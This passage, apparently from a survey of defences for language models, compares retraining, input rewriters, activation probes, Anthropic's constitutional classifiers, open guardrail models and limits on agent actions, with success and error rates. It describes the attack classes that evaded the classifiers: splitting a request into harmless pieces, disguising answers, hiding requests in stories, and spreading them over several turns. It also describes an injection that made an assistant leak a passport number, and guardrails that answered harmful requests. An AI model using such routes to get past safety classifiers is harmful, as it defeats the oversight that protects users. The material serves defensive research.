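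A company has to repeat these tests whenever it changes the model, because later training can weaken earlier protection. It must also decide whether to delay a release or ship a model with a known weakness. Even when retraining works, the effort needed for an attack grows proportionally less than the effort put into retraining.

### Rewriting the input

A defender can instead try to undo an attack before the text reaches the model. In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) trained a separate model, Atinter, to do this and left the classifier unchanged. Atinter is a version of the language model T5 with 220 million parameters. They attacked a BERT classifier with TextFooler, which swaps words step by step until the classifier errs, and trained Atinter to turn the text from every step back into the original and to leave unaltered texts unchanged.

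The table gives attack success rates on short film reviews. Accuracy on clean reviews was 92.4% without a defence, 88.4% after adversarial retraining and 92.0% with the rewriter.

| Attack | What it changes | No defence | Retraining | Rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | words | 95.2% | 94.3% | 76.0% |
| PWWS | words | 86.6% | 86.8% | 77.1% |
| BAE | words | 66.1% | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| TextBugger | words and characters | 68.7% | 76.9% | 59.5% |
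| DeepWordBug | characters | 81.4% | 89.9% | 74.7% |

The rewriter was trained only on TextFooler, but it also helped against three of the other four attacks, including one that changes only characters. TextFooler's success rate fell by 19 points, while the others fell by at most 10 and BAE's barely changed. BAE chooses its replacement words with a language model, and Gupta and colleagues suspect that this makes its changes too different from TextFooler's. Retraining did so badly in this comparison that beating it is weak evidence for the rewriter, and even with the rewriter, three of the five attacks still succeeded about three-quarters of the time.

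The rewriter's main attraction is that developers can reuse it. Without further training, it lowered TextFooler's success rate on another classifier, RoBERTa, from 95.0% to 74.9%. On a BERT classifier for news topics, a rewriter trained on film reviews lowered TextFooler's success rate from 81.8% to 69.2%, while one trained on news lowered it to 27.0%. On the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the rewriter made almost no difference. Larger rewriters protected better, and a version with 3 billion parameters reduced the average success rate of the five attacks to 54.1%, compared with 70.6% for the standard version.

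Rewriting adds processing time to every request. Gupta and colleagues measured 95 milliseconds per text, compared with 22 for a retrained classifier. They also note that an attacker could target the rewriter itself, which they did not test. An attacker who knows about the rewriter could look for changes that it leaves in place, or for harmless-looking words that it rewrites wrongly.

Later tests on images and misspelled text, described above, have not shown rewriting to be dependable. For a chat model, rewriting would help most when it turns a disguised request into a plain one that the model already refuses. It would do little for a request that is harmful because of earlier messages, unless the rewriter is also given the rest of the conversation.

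### Probes on the model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate how much it adds for Gemma 3 27B. A probe on all 46 layers, with 4,096 activations in each, takes $2\times46\times4{,}096$, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

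*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tests probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because people who defend computer systems ask very similar questions. The team trained the probes on short requests and conversations of several turns. The tests included three kinds of prompt that were not in the training data: very long prompts, published jailbreaks, and harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had worked into a story. The table compares a simple probe, the probe the team selected for further experiments, and a separate call to Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the request.

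| Test | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary coding requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| False alarms, harmless security conversations | 8.20% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| False alarms, very long coding prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Missed, short attacks | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
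| Missed, attacks over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Missed, attacks in very long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Missed, published jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Missed, attacks hidden in stories | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The simple probe failed on long prompts because it averages over all tokens. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score 10 each, and 900,000 harmless ones score −1. The average is almost exactly −1, so the probe does not flag the prompt. The selected probe averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average, which here would be 10. Neither probe was trained on long prompts, so the better design closed that part of the gap without more examples.

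Probe design did not solve the problem of requests hidden in stories. The selected probe missed 42% of them, although Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each story once and got no feedback from the probe. An attacker who could try repeatedly would probably do better. A more sensitive probe missed only 3.94% of the stories, but it raised false alarms on 44% of the long coding prompts. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

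Unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain the misses either. The selected probe caught nearly all the published jailbreaks, which were new to it, but missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, a type it had been trained on.

Even a low rate of false alarms can be a problem because attacks are rare. Suppose 100 requests in a million are attacks. At the table's rates for short requests, the selected probe would catch 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms. A second check can separate the false alarms from the attacks. The team passed only the uncertain cases, about 8% of requests, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the combination had a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone. These error rates are very uncertain, but the approach clearly avoids most of the cost of running Flash on every request. Google has deployed probes based on this work with Gemini.

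### Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced a pair of classifiers, one for the user's messages and one for the model's answers. Both were trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about which content is allowed. Because the rules describe the harm itself, developers can change them and generate new training examples without waiting for someone to invent an attack.

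According to Anthropic, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Two classes of attack later got past it. In one, the attacker scattered a request through a longer text in harmless-looking pieces. In the other, the attacker got the model to disguise its answer so that the second classifier could not interpret it without seeing the question.

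Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a classifier that takes the question and the answer together. To save compute, they screened traffic before it reached this classifier, at first with a small language model and later with a probe. In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. For each version, paid testers looked for a single attack that would draw out detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A "serious flaw" in the table is an attack that worked on more than five of the questions.

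| System | Added computation, with the separate pair as 100 | Serious flaws per million attempts | Requests refused in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small model, then classifier | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system adds only about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. Its apparent advantage in robustness is less certain, because testers found just one serious flaw in 198,000 attempts. If the system were only as robust as the single large classifier, the expected number of serious flaws would be 1.75, so finding one is unsurprising. For the separate pair, the expected number is 3.7, so an improvement over that version is more likely but not proven. Still, in about 1,736 hours of testing the final system, no tester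 found a method that worked on all eight questions.

Paid testers are not the strongest attackers. They also found no such universal method for the version with the small model, but outside experts later found one, using automated tools and substantial effort. Classifiers therefore go through a cycle much like retraining, in which attackers find a new class of attack and developers respond. The main difference is that retraining a classifier takes less work. It does not alter the main model, so the developer doesn't have to test all of that model's abilities again.

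A classifier can help even when it has the same kind of gap as the model, because an attack has to fool both. Suppose 10% of attacks fool the model and 5% fool the classifier. If these failures are independent, 0.5% of attacks succeed, but if every attack that fools the classifier also fools the model, 5% do. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, which is one reason to combine a probe with a classifier.

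Attacks that get past a classifier can also make the model's answers less accurate. Two attacks that split up the question and disguised the answer lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Such attacks would be less useful to someone who wants reliable technical help, but the difference between the two results suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

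### When the classifier has to cover more

A refusal rate of 0.05% is possible partly because the forbidden subject is narrow and rare in everyday use. Claude Fable 5 has broader safeguards, which also cover cybersecurity, where harmful and harmless requests overlap much more. Anthropic gave the model's classifiers a larger safety margin than those of earlier models, so a request must look very clearly safe to get through. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic says keeping both false alarms and misses low takes repeated tuning.

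The Hacker News (2026) reports that this happened in under 5% of sessions at launch. That figure includes real attacks, so the rate of false alarms must be lower. An outside bug bounty of over 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak. However, *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests in which the safeguards interfered, and Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. A scientist who asks similar questions would have had the same trouble, even if the average effect on users was small.

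Anthropic also has Claude check its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system adds a short instruction after each answer and the model then rates the conversation for possible harm. This takes little computation because the model has already processed the conversation. At a 1% false alarm rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of those the classifier had marked as high priority.

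Since June 2026, these checks have revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, so they catch some unfamiliar attacks. But the 78% figure measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't reflect harmful conversations that both miss. An attack that makes a request seem harmless to the model could also affect the model's rating of it. The model also gives the rating after it answers, so the rating helps the company find and stop repeated misuse but can't prevent the first harmful answer.

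### Ten guardrail models on new prompts

Smaller developers often rely on guardrail models, ready-made classifiers they can download and place in front of a chat model. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. Many of the new prompts put a request in a business or research setting. The scores below are the shares of prompts that the guardrails classified correctly.

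| Guardrail model | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |

These are accuracy figures, and both sets included harmless prompts. The new set had only ten harmless prompts, so Qwen3Guard must have detected between 29% and 36% of the harmful ones. Its overall results imply that it detected about 90% of the harmful public prompts. Its detection of harmful prompts therefore fell by far more than the margin of error of about 8 points.

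The cause of this gap is less clear. The guardrail models may have been trained on the public prompts or very similar ones, which would make this the familiar gap between known and unseen attacks. But the new prompts also differ in style, and Young wrote them with promising attacks in mind. Some may not deserve the label "harmful". One published example is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and many people would want a guardrail to allow it.

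Young recommends choosing guardrails by how well they generalise, and names Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B as the one that generalises best. This advice is doubtful on the evidence here. That model's score dropped little mainly because it had already done badly on the public prompts. Even a useless program that flagged everything would have scored 93% on the new set.

Adding a guardrail can also introduce new failures. Two of the ten guardrails sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. These figures are approximate because they come from an automated check for long, conversational responses. A developer can avoid most of the danger by never showing users the guardrail's own text.

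### Limits on what a system can do

Ordinary software can restrict a system's actions whatever input its model receives. For example, an email assistant might be unable to delete messages, or might be able to write only to addresses its user has approved. These restrictions don't depend on recognising an attack, so they don't require a list of attacks or a perturbation set.

The protection can be written as a simple bound. Let $P$ be the set of action sequences that the software permits, $h(a)$ the harm done by a sequence $a$, and $f(x)$ the sequence that the system carries out after input $x$. The software ensures that $f(x)$ is always in $P$, so

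$$\max_x\,h\bigl(f(x)\bigr)\;\le\;\max_{a\in P}\,h(a).$$

The maximum on the left covers every possible input, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. If an assistant can pay only the suppliers on a list, up to a total of 200 dollars a day, no input can make it exceed that limit or pay anyone else. In Google's tests of Gemini, injected text made an assistant pass on a passport number. Limiting messages to approved addresses would stop any such attack that relies on sending the number to the attacker's own address, even if the injected text completely fooled the model.

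The bound covers whole sequences because harmless steps can combine into a harmful one. Reading a private file or opening a web page may be harmless on its own, but an assistant that does both could put the file's contents into the web address it requests. A developer can close this route by cutting off web access once the assistant has read private data. The guarantee fails if the rules miss any route out of the system or if the software that enforces them has an error.

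These rules also block useful work. An assistant that can write only to approved addresses cannot answer a new customer. One that can't take actions after reading outside material can summarise an invoice but can't pay it, because the payment depends on the invoice's contents. The rules most restrict tasks in which outside text should determine the next step, and people often use agents for these tasks.

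Asking the user to approve risky actions restores some of this usefulness, but the protection then depends on the user's attention. If an assistant asks for approval 40 times a day and one request in a thousand is malicious, the user will see a malicious one about every 25 days, after approving nearly a thousand harmless ones. Many people would have stopped reading them by then. It makes more sense to ask only about rare actions that are hard to undo, and to block or allow the rest automatically.

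Limits on actions do much less for a chat model, whose harmful output is text. They also don't stop an agent from giving its user a false summary, since writing summaries is permitted. The nearest equivalent for a chat model is to leave dangerous knowledge out of its training data, as in the filtering experiments described earlier. That protection doesn't depend on how a request is worded either, but it also prevents the model from sharing the knowledge with people who have a good reason to ask, such as biologists who work on vaccines.
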